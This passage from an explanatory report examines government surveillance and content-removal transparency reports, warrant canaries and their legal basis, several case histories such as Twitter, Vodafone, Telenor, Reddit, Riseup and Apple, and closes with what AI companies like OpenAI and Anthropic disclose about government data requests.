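Every reporting band starts at zero because the government does not want foreign spies or terrorists to learn which services it isn't watching. As a result, a company that has received no demands cannot prove it, and its customers may suspect it of helping the NSA. A company that receives hundreds of demands benefits, because its customers can't tell that it has received any.

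Twitter tried to publish more detailed figures. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report on the second half of 2013. The draft gave exact totals and, as alternatives, ranges of 1–99 for each type of demand and 1–24 for all types combined. Because the ranges started at one rather than zero, readers could have seen whether Twitter had received any demands. The FBI replied in September that the information was classified, and Twitter sued.

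The Ninth Circuit ruled against Twitter in *Twitter v. Garland* in March 2023. It applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for the government to pass, because the rule restricted speech based on its content. After reading classified declarations that Twitter's lawyers could not see, the judges accepted that the figures would help adversaries decide which channels to use or avoid. Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the unclassified evidence was enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. EFF, which supported Twitter in court, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference".

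The government's reasoning is most persuasive for current figures at a small service, where a terrorist group would learn from a count of zero that it was a safe place to talk. It is less clear what anybody could have learned in 2023 from Twitter's totals for 2013, when the service had hundreds of millions of users. Information stays classified for ten years by default, and the figures were more than nine years old. The government may have explained this in its classified declarations, but Twitter couldn't contest them, and the public cannot read them.

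### Vodafone and governments that did not need to ask

The mobile operator Vodafone found a more basic limit when it tried to count the government demands it received in 29 countries. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) explains that in most of them the company controls the equipment for intercepting calls and uses it when an agency sends a demand. In a "small number of countries", however, the law gives agencies a permanent connection to the network. They can listen without telling Vodafone, so it has no demands to count. A low or missing number could therefore mean either that the state intercepted few calls or that it intercepted many through its own connection.

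Vodafone did not name these countries because it feared for its staff there. Its privacy officer, Stephen Deadman, publicly called on governments to disconnect the direct links, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. If Vodafone had not disclosed the links, readers might have taken the gaps in the report's figures to mean there was no surveillance.

Vodafone also could not publish figures for some of the remaining countries. Some banned any disclosure. In others the law was unclear, and Vodafone published nothing if officials told it not to or did not reply. Nine governments already published totals, which Vodafone linked to instead of giving its own. In at least ten countries, a local operator was disclosing this kind of information for the first time.

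The report also shows how little a company may know about its own part in surveillance. In each country, a few employees with security clearance handle the demands without seeing the background to the investigation, and the law may forbid them to tell their managers that a demand has arrived. Directors who approve a report like Vodafone's may therefore not know what their company did, and asking who knew can lead to a few employees who could go to prison for answering.

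Vodafone thought that governments had the main duty to publish. Each operator sees only part of what a state does, and if an agency sends the same demand to five operators, their combined reports count it five times. Different ways of counting are a bigger problem. In Vodafone's example, one warrant covers five people, each with eight communications services and several devices. An operator could record that as one demand or as more than 100.

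These are good reasons for governments to publish, but not for companies to stop. Official counts can be badly wrong, as the Metropolitan Police's first figures on drill music were. Outsiders are more likely to catch such mistakes if the companies that received the requests publish counts too. Vodafone itself stopped publishing after 2015, according to Ballard and Parsons.

Vodafone's report was also selective. Access Now pointed out that it did not mention Tempora, a British programme for tapping internet cables. Leaked documents had named Vodafone as a participant. British law may have prevented Vodafone from mentioning the programme. Still, readers could learn much from the report about surveillance in Egypt or India, but not about this programme in Vodafone's home country.

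### Telenor in Myanmar

After Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, the Norwegian operator Telenor published each order it received, not just a count. One of the first required operators to block Facebook. Telenor's *Directive to block social media service* (2021) states that the order had a basis in Myanmar's law but that Telenor did not think it was necessary or proportionate, and that the company had decided to comply on 4 February. Customers who tried to open Facebook saw a page explaining that the authorities had ordered the block.

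This is an unusually complete account of a shared decision. The public could see who gave the order, when and on what legal basis, what the company thought of it, and what it did. Telenor did not attribute its decision to comply to the ministry. It also told users about the block as it affected them, whereas a report six months later would have reached few of them.

Telenor's disclosure of the directives lasted two weeks. On 14 February the company announced that it could no longer disclose them, and a spokeswoman told AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that this reflected its "overall judgement of the situation". On 1 March Telenor (2021) explained that it had to balance transparency against the safety of its employees. The orders continued, including a shutdown of mobile data in mid-March, which Telenor publicly protested.

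In September 2021, Telenor explained that it was leaving Myanmar because staying would have required it to activate interception equipment for the authorities, which Norwegian and international sanctions prohibited. It completed the sale of the business on 25 March 2022. Its customers remained at risk because the new owner took over their records and the decision about the equipment. After leaving, Telenor published a page about how it had handled the orders, *Directives from Myanmar authorities 1 February 2021-25 March 2022*.

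Telenor's experience suggests that detailed disclosure is hardest to sustain where people need it most. A junta that wants to hide its orders can threaten the local staff of the company that publishes them, and a responsible company will then stop. Even after Telenor stopped, anyone following its list could tell roughly when updating it had become unsafe.

### When the law requires reports

Voluntary reports leave companies to decide what to count. Germany and the European Union have tried making reports compulsory, mainly for content moderation.

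Germany's Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG, required large social media platforms from 2018 to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to report on complaints every six months. The state defined which posts were illegal, users complained, and the platforms, rather than officials, decided which posts to remove. Someone whose post was removed could therefore blame either the law or the platform. The reports were supposed to show the public how platforms used their discretion.

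The first reports covered the first half of 2018. Twitter counted about 265,000 complaints and YouTube about 215,000, while Facebook, which had far more German users than Twitter, counted complaints about only 1,704 pieces of content. In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete figure. Facebook had counted only complaints made through a special NetzDG form, which the office considered too hard to find, and left out illegal posts that users had reported through the ordinary buttons. Facebook replied that its reports complied with the law and that the law lacked clarity.

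*Regulating Transparency?* (2020), by Ben Wagner and colleagues, compared how Facebook and Twitter let users report content under NetzDG. Twitter had built the option into its normal reporting menu, while Facebook kept it on a separate page. The difference in their complaint figures therefore reflected these designs more than the amount of illegal content on each platform. Facebook's low number still looked good, because readers could take it as a sign that few people had anything to complain about.

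The fine shows that a regulator can correct a misleading count, whereas people could only complain about one in a voluntary report. But the regulator imposed it a year after the report, and only on a company whose figure was implausible next to its competitors'. An undercount of a third would have been harder to spot.

The EU's Digital Services Act has largely replaced NetzDG and covers more ground. Online services above a certain size must publish yearly figures, including the number of orders they received from each member state's authorities to remove content or provide information. The largest platforms must report twice a year. They must also explain each moderation decision to the user and submit the explanation to a public database. Access Now credits the law with boosting transparency reporting.

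The database is huge but unreliable. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), by Stefano Cresci and two colleagues at Italy's National Research Council, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. It compared them with the platforms' own reports and found that much of the data was inconsistent, with X's the worst, and that platforms interpreted the categories differently. The study covers only this early period, and the Commission has since introduced standard templates for the reports.

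The database also has a deliberate gap that matters in disputes over who made a decision. Platforms do not have to explain removals that a national authority formally ordered, and those orders appear only as totals in the periodic reports. If the police instead report a post for breaking the platform's rules, as in the drill case, the removal can enter the database as the platform's own decision. The EU's system therefore gives more detail about decisions that platforms present as their own than about those in which the state was openly involved.

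### What readers learn

Transparency reports could inform the public, make governments ask for less, help companies refuse their requests, or show who was responsible for a decision. The evidence is strongest that they inform the public, although much depends on the quality of the report.

Ballard and Parsons assessed reports by 13 telecom companies in Canada, Britain and the United States, published between 2013 and 2020. They scored each company on five criteria: how detailed its figures were, whether it published regularly in one place, whether customers could find out about demands for their data, how well it explained its internal procedures, and how well it explained the outside laws. A company fulfilled a criterion if it met at least three-quarters of the requirements.

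Only AT&T, Verizon and Telefónica met the requirement for detail, which included reporting how many customers the requests affected. Only two Canadian companies, Rogers and TekSavvy, met the requirement to let customers find things out. TekSavvy first answered its critics' questions in an open letter, then changed its policies in response to later questions. British companies could not publish the number of interception warrants, but they explained the law better.

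Shaw and Videotron, also Canadian, cited voluntary government guidelines and reported in bands of 0–100, so readers could not tell whether the companies had received any requests. Ballard and Parsons write that this gives only "the illusion of transparency". The guidelines allowed this vaguer format, and the two companies chose it although no secrecy law forced them to. The government and the companies could each point to the other as the reason.

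Mary Graham argues that disclosure works when the information improves in scope, accuracy and use over time. Her example in *Disclosure Dilemmas* is American financial reporting, which began in the 1930s without standard formats and left out railways and banks. Investors found the data useful and pressed for more, and each crisis led Congress to strengthen the rules. Transparency reports have fewer readers who can use the data and press for more. An investor can sell a share, but someone who learns that their phone company received 40,000 demands may have no better company to switch to, and no way to find out whether any of the demands were about them.

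### Whether governments ask for less

Google had predicted that governments would censor less. The main study of whether transparency reports change governments' behaviour is by Christopher Parsons, then at the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. He examined telecom companies' voluntary reports using a model developed by Graham and two colleagues. According to Citizen Lab's *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports* (2017), he found them only partly effective. Companies may respond to criticism by publishing more, but governments do not necessarily become more open about their own activities. Parsons is more critical in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* (2017), calling the reports "largely ineffective in prodding governments to behave more accountably".

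This was an interpretation of documents and events from a few years, mainly in Canada, and it did not measure how many demands governments would have made without the reports. That would be hard to measure, because companies that don't publish reports have no public figures for comparison. Ballard and Parsons acknowledged that they, too, had not tested whether better reports led to more accountability.

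One Canadian figure that did fall was the number of police requests to phone companies for "tower dumps", the records of every phone that connected to a particular mast at a particular time. Rogers and Telus challenged one such order, which covered tens of thousands of customers, and an Ontario court ruled it unconstitutional in 2016. OpenMedia's *Rogers’ Transparency Report is step in the right direction for privacy* welcomed the steep drop in requests that followed. The lawsuit is a likelier cause of the drop than Rogers' report, which made it visible.

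In the United States, by contrast, government demands have risen despite transparency reports. Whittaker, citing Wired, reports that the Department of Homeland Security has issued more than 185,000 subpoenas without judicial oversight since January 2025, and that the pace has climbed steeply. Most large technology companies were publishing reports throughout. Demands might have grown even faster without them, but the prospect of having their subpoenas counted in a company's statistics evidently did not deter officials much.

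The reason may be that a count doesn't embarrass any particular official. An official who sends one improper subpoena adds one to a country's total of thousands. Google's first report would have counted a request for a critic's emails the same way as a request for a murderer's.

### Reddit's refusals

Reddit's recent reports are more specific. Its report for January to June 2026 covers a period of widespread protests against ICE after the killings of two US citizens in Minneapolis. Reddit said it had resisted four grand jury subpoenas about posts on ICE's actions because the users appeared to be exercising their First Amendment rights. A grand jury hears prosecutors' evidence in secret and decides whether to bring charges, and prosecutors can issue subpoenas in its name. Reddit said prosecutors had either withdrawn the four subpoenas or not pursued them.

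Reddit disclosed in an earlier report that Homeland Security had sent it 21 administrative subpoenas in the second half of 2025. An agency issues these subpoenas itself. EFF lists 11 accounts from that period that had criticised ICE, and three subpoenas that the department withdrew after Reddit objected. Only Reddit appeared to publish separate numbers for the department, so EFF had to find the other cases through news reports and lawsuits.

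Other companies on EFF's list complied with demands that came without a judge's order. Google gave ICE data about a student who had attended a pro-Palestinian protest. PayPal and Venmo handed over a Minnesota racial justice group's data within two weeks, and T-Mobile provided data on a Minnesota journalist on the day of the request. Reddit's published refusals of similar demands make it harder for a company that complies to claim that it had no choice. The company could still argue that its case was different, for example because the request looked routine or the user did not object after being told.

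These withdrawals resulted from Reddit's objections and the users' lawsuits, not from the reports. The public learned of the 2026 refusals in November, after they had happened. A published refusal might, however, encourage another company to refuse. Writing for EFF in *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back on ICE Subpoenas*, Trujillo (2026) argues that companies should announce that they will hand over nothing without a court order, and should challenge unlawful subpoenas in court themselves, which would discourage ICE from sending more. This is plausible, and the tower dump case supports it, but nobody has yet shown that one company's report led another to refuse.

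Refusing also did less to stop the government than Reddit's summary suggests. In early 2026 ICE, relying on a law about imports and tariffs, sent Reddit a summons for the identity of a user who had criticised the agency. Reddit told the user, whose lawyers went to court, and the government withdrew the summons. The next day, according to the lawyers in *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision* (Civil Liberties Defense Center, 2026), a grand jury subpoena demanded the same information and more. In June Judge James Boasberg refused to block it. The user appealed, and *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (Trujillo, 2026) reported that the case was still pending in late October.

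The Intercept (2026) revealed this subpoena in April, and Whittaker treats it as one of the four in Reddit's report. If so, Reddit's description of it as withdrawn or not pursued is odd, because the government had won in June and was still in court in October. The subpoena may fall outside the four, or Reddit may have been describing prosecutors' dealings with the company rather than with the user. A case number or an outcome for each of the four would settle the question, though grand jury secrecy might prevent Reddit from publishing either. *Lawsuit says feds are abusing the grand jury process* (Marx, 2026) describes a lawsuit, unsealed in November, which alleges that prosecutors also used subpoenas to seek the identities of ICE's critics from Bluesky, X and Meta.

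The refusals were also rare compared with Reddit's disclosures. In the first half of 2025 it received 1,179 law enforcement requests from around the world and disclosed data in 82 per cent of cases, or more than 900, according to The Next Web's *A grand jury is trying to force Reddit to unmask a user*. Most of the requests it granted probably concerned ordinary crimes, and Reddit would have been wrong to refuse them. But a reader who remembers only the four refusals will overestimate how often Reddit refuses.

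### Who a count holds responsible

Transparency reports present surveillance as a series of state demands and company responses. That is accurate for warrants, but companies can also help in ways they would not record as responses to a demand. Parsons found that Canadian companies routinely left out how they took part in government surveillance when no law required it. He worried that reporting addresses the secrecy of surveillance but not its cause, which is the companies' own role in making it possible. Ballard and Parsons similarly warn that published facts can conceal a company's efforts to coach officials on how to get data. Reports can also make compliance look like openness, since a company can hand over data thousands of times and be praised for publishing the count.

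Citizen Lab's *Christopher Parsons on the effectiveness of telecommunications transparency reports* (2015) summarises earlier work in which Parsons noted that Canadian reports counted requests without the context needed to judge their significance. He wanted companies to publish the handbooks they give the police, which list what an agency can ask for and how. Unlike a count of requests, a handbook would show what a company had decided to make available before any demand arrived.

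A count of government requests can leave out important facts, as the NSA's letters to American phone companies after 2001 show. If the companies had published transparency reports, the public would have seen an average of about 30 letters a year. That was a tiny number compared with ordinary police requests, but each letter could cover bulk access to calls and records. The count also wouldn't have shown that two of the companies had volunteered.

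Transparency reports show more clearly who was responsible when they describe individual decisions. In its notice about Facebook, Telenor named the ministry and admitted that it had chosen to comply. Reddit described the kind of post involved and gave its reason for objecting. Both companies could give these details because they were free, at least for a while, to describe what had happened. Vodafone suggested that governments tell companies which official authorised a demand. Few reports include that name, and without it a legislator who finds a bad demand in a company's statistics does not know whom to summon.

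## Warrant canaries and what they achieved

A company cannot include a secret order in its transparency report if a gag order forbids mentioning it. Some companies get round this with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that they have received no secret order. When one arrives, they stop publishing the statement so that readers can guess why. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill before it harmed people.

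Just Security's *Twitter's First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* traces the idea to American librarians, who put up signs saying the FBI had not called and asked readers to watch for the signs to be removed. The cloud storage company rsync.net was doing the same online by 2010.

Companies copied the librarians mainly because of national security letters. The Justice Department's inspector general found that between 2003 and 2006 the FBI had sent some letters without proper authorisation and others with factual errors, but recipients could not complain in public. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider, challenged one in court in 2004 and could not reveal that he had done so until 2010.

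### The argument that silence is legal

The argument for canaries in EFF's *What is a warrant canary?* starts from the fact that a gag order binds only a company that has received an order. Until then, the company may truthfully report that it has received none. Once an order arrives, the company must keep quiet, which it can do by dropping the statement. To hide the change, the government would have to make the company keep publishing a statement that was no longer true.

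The First Amendment makes that difficult. The Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that New Hampshire could not force drivers to display its motto, "Live Free or Die", on their licence plates. Courts have sometimes upheld compulsory statements, such as health warnings on cigarettes, but they have relied on those statements being true. Judge Robert Sack, of the federal appeals court in New York, thought forced speech might be worse than forced silence. He suggested in 2011 that Galileo's case would be less infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the Earth moves, without also making him deny it.

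*Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* (Wexler, 2014) argues that canaries undermine one of the government's defences of gag orders. The government had argued that a gag covers only information that the government itself supplied. But a company that has reported for years that it received no such orders was already speaking on the subject before the FBI arrived, so the gag interrupts its existing speech.

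The argument against the legality of canaries is that the law on national security letters forbids a recipient to "disclose to any person" that the FBI has asked for records, and makes no exception for a prearranged signal. If two people agree that a drawn curtain means the police have visited, drawing the curtain passes on the message. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, said in 2014 that every lawyer he had consulted expected a court to treat removing a canary much like announcing the order. Anyone who knowingly breaks such a gag to obstruct an investigation can go to prison for up to five years. EFF believed canaries were legal, but it still advised companies to ask a court before removing one.

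The objection to compelled lies seems stronger for a new statement than for an old one. If a company publishes a canary dated 31 March and receives an order in May, the March statement is still true, so a judge could order the company to leave it online without making it lie. But to renew the canary at the end of June, the company would have to publish a false statement. An undated canary lacks this advantage, because the company must take it down to signal that it has received an order, and that looks more like disclosure.

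### What the courts have decided

No public ruling settles whether the US government can make a company keep publishing a canary that is no longer true. A court may have considered the question under seal, since the dispute would be about a secret order.

Twitter's lawsuit over its draft transparency report came closest to testing canaries in court. Most lawyers who followed canaries had expected a company to publish one, receive an order and then resist an instruction to leave the canary up. Twitter instead asked in advance for the right to report "zero" for any type of order it had not received. The government argued that Twitter had to follow a settlement other companies had signed, even for types of order Twitter had never received, a position Just Security describes as strange. Twitter complained that smaller firms were already publishing zeros without asking permission.

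Twitter lost, and parts of the Ninth Circuit ruling would help the government in a canary case. An FBI official had said that detailed figures would expose, among other things, whether and when a company had received a particular type of order, which a canary also exposes. The official also predicted that other companies would follow Twitter's example and that adversaries would learn from the combined figures where the FBI was looking. The judges accepted this reasoning. But Twitter wanted to publish true figures, so the court never had to consider whether the government could force a company to make a false statement.

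Reports of zero have continued since the ruling because the law on reporting bands applies only to companies under a gag, and a company that has never received a secret order is not under one. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, reported "None" for national security requests in every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025.

Australia has outlawed canaries for only one kind of warrant. Under a 2015 law, police and intelligence agencies need a "journalist information warrant" to search phone and internet records for a journalist's source. Disclosing the "existence or non-existence" of such a warrant is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, so a phone company cannot lawfully publish a canary saying that none exists. American lawyers would probably challenge a similar law in the United States as a ban on truthful speech by people who have received no warrant, but Australia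 has no equivalent of the First Amendment.

### What happened to individual canaries

The canary at rsync.net states that nobody has served a warrant on the company or searched its premises. The company signs it cryptographically and includes recent news headlines to show that it was not written long beforehand. The company also warns that somebody could force it to sign a false canary. A canary that keeps appearing is therefore reassuring only if the legal theory behind it, that the government cannot compel a false statement, is correct.

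Apple included a canary in its first transparency report in November 2013, writing that it had "never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act". The NSA had relied on Section 215 to collect Americans' calling records in bulk. In September 2014 observers noticed that the sentence was missing from Apple's newer reports and suspected that an order had arrived. Wexler thought this was probably a false alarm, because Apple had begun to report all its national security orders as one combined band, with no separate line for each type.

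Reddit's report for 2014 stated that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. The next report, published on 31 March 2016, omitted that statement, as Fortune (2016) noted. When users asked, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other". His reply strongly suggests that Reddit had received a classified request, because a company that had only tidied its report could have said so. Users still could not tell what kind of request it was, how many accounts it covered or whether Reddit had objected.

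Silent Circle, which sold encrypted phone calls, removed its canary in 2016. It told the technology news site TechCrunch that this was a business decision and that it had received no warrant for user data. Taken literally, that denial does not cover national security letters, which are not warrants. But the company was moving towards selling software to businesses and may have lost interest in maintaining the page. Its explanation may well be true, although a company under a gag order would have good reason to give the same one.

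The best evidence that a canary can work comes from Riseup, a Seattle collective that provides email to activists. It missed a canary update in the autumn of 2016, and its cryptic tweets encouraged speculation. In February 2017, Riseup confirmed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants with a gag order. It had complied after running out of legal options, because the alternative was contempt of court.

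The users who had guessed that a secret order existed were right, but many had feared an operation against political activists, and the warrants concerned a ransomware scheme and a group that extorted money by knocking websites offline. Riseup concluded that its canary had been too broad, since a minor event had triggered the same signal as a catastrophe would have. It rewrote the canary to cover threats to the whole system, such as handing over encryption keys. It also began encrypting each user's stored email so that Riseup could not read it.

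Riseup could explain itself within months, but most recipients of national security letters wait much longer. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024) estimated the length of gag orders by measuring the time between a letter's date and its publication. It warns that recent gags look shorter than they really are, because letters with long gags have not been published yet. A letter from 2022 with a four-year gag would not appear until 2026, when few people would still be wondering why a canary disappeared.

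### What Canary Watch found

In 2015 EFF and four partners, including the Freedom of the Press Foundation and New York University's law school, started Canary Watch, a website that listed canaries and monitored them for changes. It had 11 canaries at launch, 50 after four months and almost 70 after a year, when the partners stopped work on it.

According to EFF, canaries were often days or weeks out of date, moved to a new address or changed slightly in wording. Some vanished and came back unchanged, and others disappeared along with the whole website. These changes caused many false alarms. Companies published canaries as text, PDFs and images, some daily and some yearly, which made automatic monitoring difficult.

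Pinterest provided one of the clearer signals. Its reports had stated "National security: 0" since July 2013, but in 2015 the figure became "0–249". A company with nothing to report could have kept reporting zero, so Pinterest had probably received an order, though even in this case EFF was not certain.

EFF wrote that Canary Watch had achieved its goals and had received no government request to close. It also argued that internet users could now do the monitoring themselves, citing how quickly news of Reddit's missing canary had spread. That is weak support, because most canary publishers lack Reddit's millions of attentive users. The problems listed in EFF's post suggest a more practical reason to stop. In 2021 the Dutch foundation NLnet agreed to fund a project to standardise and automate canaries, but the project did not take place as planned, according to NLnet's *Canarytail*.

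### How much a missing canary should change your mind

False alarms matter more than they might seem to. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 10 per cent chance of receiving a secret order in a given year. If it receives one, it withdraws its canary 80 per cent of the time. If it does not, it still withdraws the canary 5 per cent of the time, through carelessness or a change of policy.

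Among 1,000 such companies, 100 receive an order and 80 of them withdraw their canaries. Of the 900 that receive nothing, 45 withdraw theirs anyway. So 80 of the 125 withdrawals follow a real order:

0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

When a company withdraws its canary, the chance that it has received an order therefore rises from 10 to 64 per cent. If the false alarm rate rises to 20 per cent, 180 companies withdraw their canaries without having received an order, and the chance is only 31 per cent.

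| Withdrawn after an order | Withdrawn without one | Chance of an order if withdrawn | Chance of an order if still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 64% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| 100% | 5% | 69% | 0% |
| 80% | 1% | 90% | 2% |
| 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |

The third and fourth rows suggest that a publisher should focus on reducing false alarms. Cutting them from 5 per cent to 1 per cent improves the signal from 64 to 90 per cent, whereas making sure that every order leads to a withdrawal improves it only to 69. In the last row, the government prevents half of the honest withdrawals, which makes a surviving canary less reassuring.

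The result also depends on how likely an order was before the canary was withdrawn. At a tiny company with a 1 per cent chance of an order, a withdrawal under the original assumptions raises that chance to only 14 per cent. At a company as large as Google, readers can assume that secret orders arrive all the time, so they would learn nothing from a canary.

### Wording, dating and signing

A publisher can avoid many false alarms by wording its canary carefully. Riseup's experience suggests making a separate statement about each event, so that removing one leaves the others in place. Cloudflare (2026), which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, lists six things it has never done, such as handing over encryption keys or installing law enforcement equipment on its network. These statements describe Cloudflare's own actions, so they would remain true if a government asked for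 the keys and Cloudflare refused. They are therefore more useful for judging the company than a statement about which orders it has received.

However, a canary that identifies a type of order more precisely is legally riskier, because it comes closer to disclosing the information that the Ninth Circuit let the FBI keep secret. *Warrant Canary* (2026), from Sayari, which sells data on corporate ownership, warns that a lapse or a change of wording "may indicate one or more conditions may no longer hold". This is safer for Sayari, but readers can't tell which condition has failed.

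A canary needs one date for the period it covers and another for when somebody last checked it. Cloudflare's data runs to December 2025, while its list is "Accurate as of June 11, 2026". Publishers disagree about how long to wait between the two. First Look Media, then the publisher of The Intercept, planned to update its canary in the first week of each month for the previous month (The Intercept, 2015). EFF recommends a gap of at least a few months, so that a company has time to go to court. ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt's free website certificates, publishes three months after each period ends to allow time to research every order (*Legal Transparency Report*, 2026). Publishing quickly is more useful to a user at risk, but waiting reduces mistakes and gives the canary a better chance of surviving a legal fight.

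A cryptographic signature shows that the holder of a private key approved the text, so an impostor who takes over the website cannot renew the canary without that key. But it does not show that the holder signed freely. Requiring a signature can also cause false alarms if the only employee with the key leaves or loses it. First Look Media wrote the tool AutoCanary to make signing easier.

A canary is also reliable only if its signer knows whether the company has received an order. Sayari qualifies its statement with "to the best of our knowledge". At a company like Vodafone, where cleared staff may not be allowed to tell their managers about an order, an executive could sign a false canary in good faith.

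Silent Circle's case suggests another precaution. A company that wants to end its canary for ordinary reasons can announce the end date well in advance, in a signed statement that still confirms it has received no order.

### Apple's encrypted backups in Britain

Wexler predicted in 2014 that companies would start sending these signals through their products. He cited Lavabit, an encrypted email service that had done something similar in 2013. Its founder shut it down after receiving secret government orders and wrote that the law prevented him from explaining why. Journalists worked out roughly what had happened. Wexler also suggested that if Apple suddenly withdrew its claim that it could not unlock customers' iPhones, users might infer that it had received a secret order.

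Something similar happened in Britain. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. The order was reportedly a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or keep the means to hand over data. The recipient may not reveal its existence without the government's permission. Two weeks later Apple stopped offering new British customers Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts backups so even Apple cannot read them. Apple wrote that it was "gravely disappointed" and had never built a back door, but it did not mention a notice.

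Withdrawing a product is a more reliable signal than deleting a canary sentence, because no company abandons a prized security feature by accident. It also does far more harm, in this case to the customers who lost the protection. The newspaper had already published the leak, so nobody can know how many people would otherwise have understood what the withdrawal meant.

Britain's Home Office would neither confirm nor deny the notice. In April 2025 the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance rejected the Home Office's attempt to keep even the existence of Apple's case secret. The public could then see that Apple was contesting something, but still could not read what the government had demanded.

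Google told Senator Ron Wyden's office that if it had received a notice under the same power, it would be unable to disclose that. This answer was accurate but uninformative, because it would be the same either way. Meta told the office that it had received no order like the one reported for Apple. In July 2025 Google also told TechCrunch that it had not received a notice. Both denials now work as informal canaries, because people will notice if either company later declines to repeat its denial.

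### A coded payment to Israel

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a contract worth about $1.2 billion, known as Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the contract contained a very different kind of signal, a secret way for the companies to warn Israel if a foreign court or agency obtained its data under a gag order.

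Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company would pay Israel a sum based on the telephone dialling code of the country concerned. A payment of 1,000 shekels would mean the United States, whose code is +1, and 3,900 shekels Italy, whose code is +39. If the gag prevented the company from indicating even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels. Google and Amazon denied that they evade their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry rejected the suggestion that it makes companies break the law. The newspapers did not report any such payment by either company.

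The legal theory behind canaries gives little support to coded payments. A company that drops a canary can argue that it has only fallen silent, and that the government is asking it to lie. A coded payment is a new message, sent after the gag order to tell the customer what the order forbids, so a court could block it without compelling a false statement.

Anyone can read a canary, including the people being watched and the legislators who oversee the surveillance, whereas the payment would inform only one government, which could then protest to another in private. Ordinary users of Google and Amazon have no similar clause in their contracts.

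### Canaries and AI companies

No AI developer is known to publish a warrant canary, and the few proposals for one have come from users. In a feature request titled *Warrant Canary*, a user asked Venice AI, a chatbot service that advertises privacy, to publish one. The user's draft, generated with the AI model DeepSeek, told readers to assume a gag order if the company went 30 days without an update. Another user replied with AI-generated objections, including that a single missed update could cause a panic and that the government might force Venice to keep the statement up. Both objections are sound, given Canary Watch's records and the unsettled law. Venice listed the request as "Backlog".

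Proton, the Swiss company that makes the AI assistant Lumo, rejects canaries for its VPN service. It calls them "not meaningful" under Swiss law because the authorities must eventually notify the target of a data request. Such notice is a better safeguard than a canary, but it may come long after the request, and it does not inform the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI report national security requests in bands that start at zero. By EFF's reasoning, a company that uses a band has probably received at least one order, since otherwise it would have no duty to use the government's format. That inference is shaky for AI companies, because OpenAI writes that the government requires reporting in ranges, and a cautious lawyer might recommend a band to a company with nothing to report. Anthropic was already using a band for 2023, so it has no published zero whose removal could signal an order.

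A canary would also do little in disputes like the one over GPT-5.6. It is useful only when a law forbids a company to speak, and OpenAI was free to announce the government's request, as it did. An AI company could still borrow Cloudflare's approach and publish a dated statement that it has never secretly changed a model's behaviour or given an agency access to users' conversations without legal process. If the company later removed either claim, its customers would at least know what to ask about.

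## What AI companies and governments disclose about demands on AI

Governments mainly demand that AI companies hand over user data, change what a model says, limit a release, or accept particular terms when a government buys a model for its own use. The companies regularly publish counts of requests for user data, but the public learns about the other demands mostly from one-off announcements, leaks and lawsuits.

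| Demand | What companies publish | What governments publish |
|---|---|---|
| User data | Counts, usually every six months | In some countries, totals covering all kinds of company |
| What a model says | Google counts removal requests. OpenAI publishes its rules for handling them | Nothing, when the Oversight Board asked 16 agencies |
| Limits on a release | Announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic about single cases | An executive order, but not the review framework it led to |
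| Terms of government use | Extracts from one OpenAI contract | Some contract records, after a lawsuit |

### Requests for user data

In the first half of 2026, officials sent OpenAI 620 requests for non-content data, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Non-content data means account details such as a name, an email address or payment information. Content means what a person typed or uploaded and what the model answered. Earlier reports from OpenAI and Anthropic show that the numbers have grown quickly.

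| Requests received | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months. ChatGPT had far more users by the end of that period, so the rise does not prove that officials became more interested in any one person's chats.

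In the second half of 2025, OpenAI provided data for 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests, but for only 1 of 10 emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received and for 7 of 20 non-content requests. Emergency requests best show a company's own choices, because they come without a warrant or subpoena and the company can decline them. OpenAI may have been strict with them, or officials may have sent requests that did not describe a real emergency.

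Anthropic's figures are low partly because it asks agencies to go directly to the customer where possible. If the police get an employee's conversations with Claude from the employer, Anthropic's count doesn't include that request. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic updated its transparency page with the number of accounts it had banned in the first half of the year, but not the number of government requests for that period.

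Google's figures are harder to use because they cover so many products. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* describes the report as a comprehensive count of government demands and gives examples from Gmail, YouTube, Google Voice and Blogger, but not from Gemini, its AI model. The total would presumably include any demands for Gemini conversations, but readers could not distinguish them from demands for email. Meta and X, the sister company of xAI, also report on government requests, but they designed their reports around social media accounts. Company-wide totals would not show how many requests concerned Meta AI or xAI's chatbot, Grok, unless the companies listed those requests separately.

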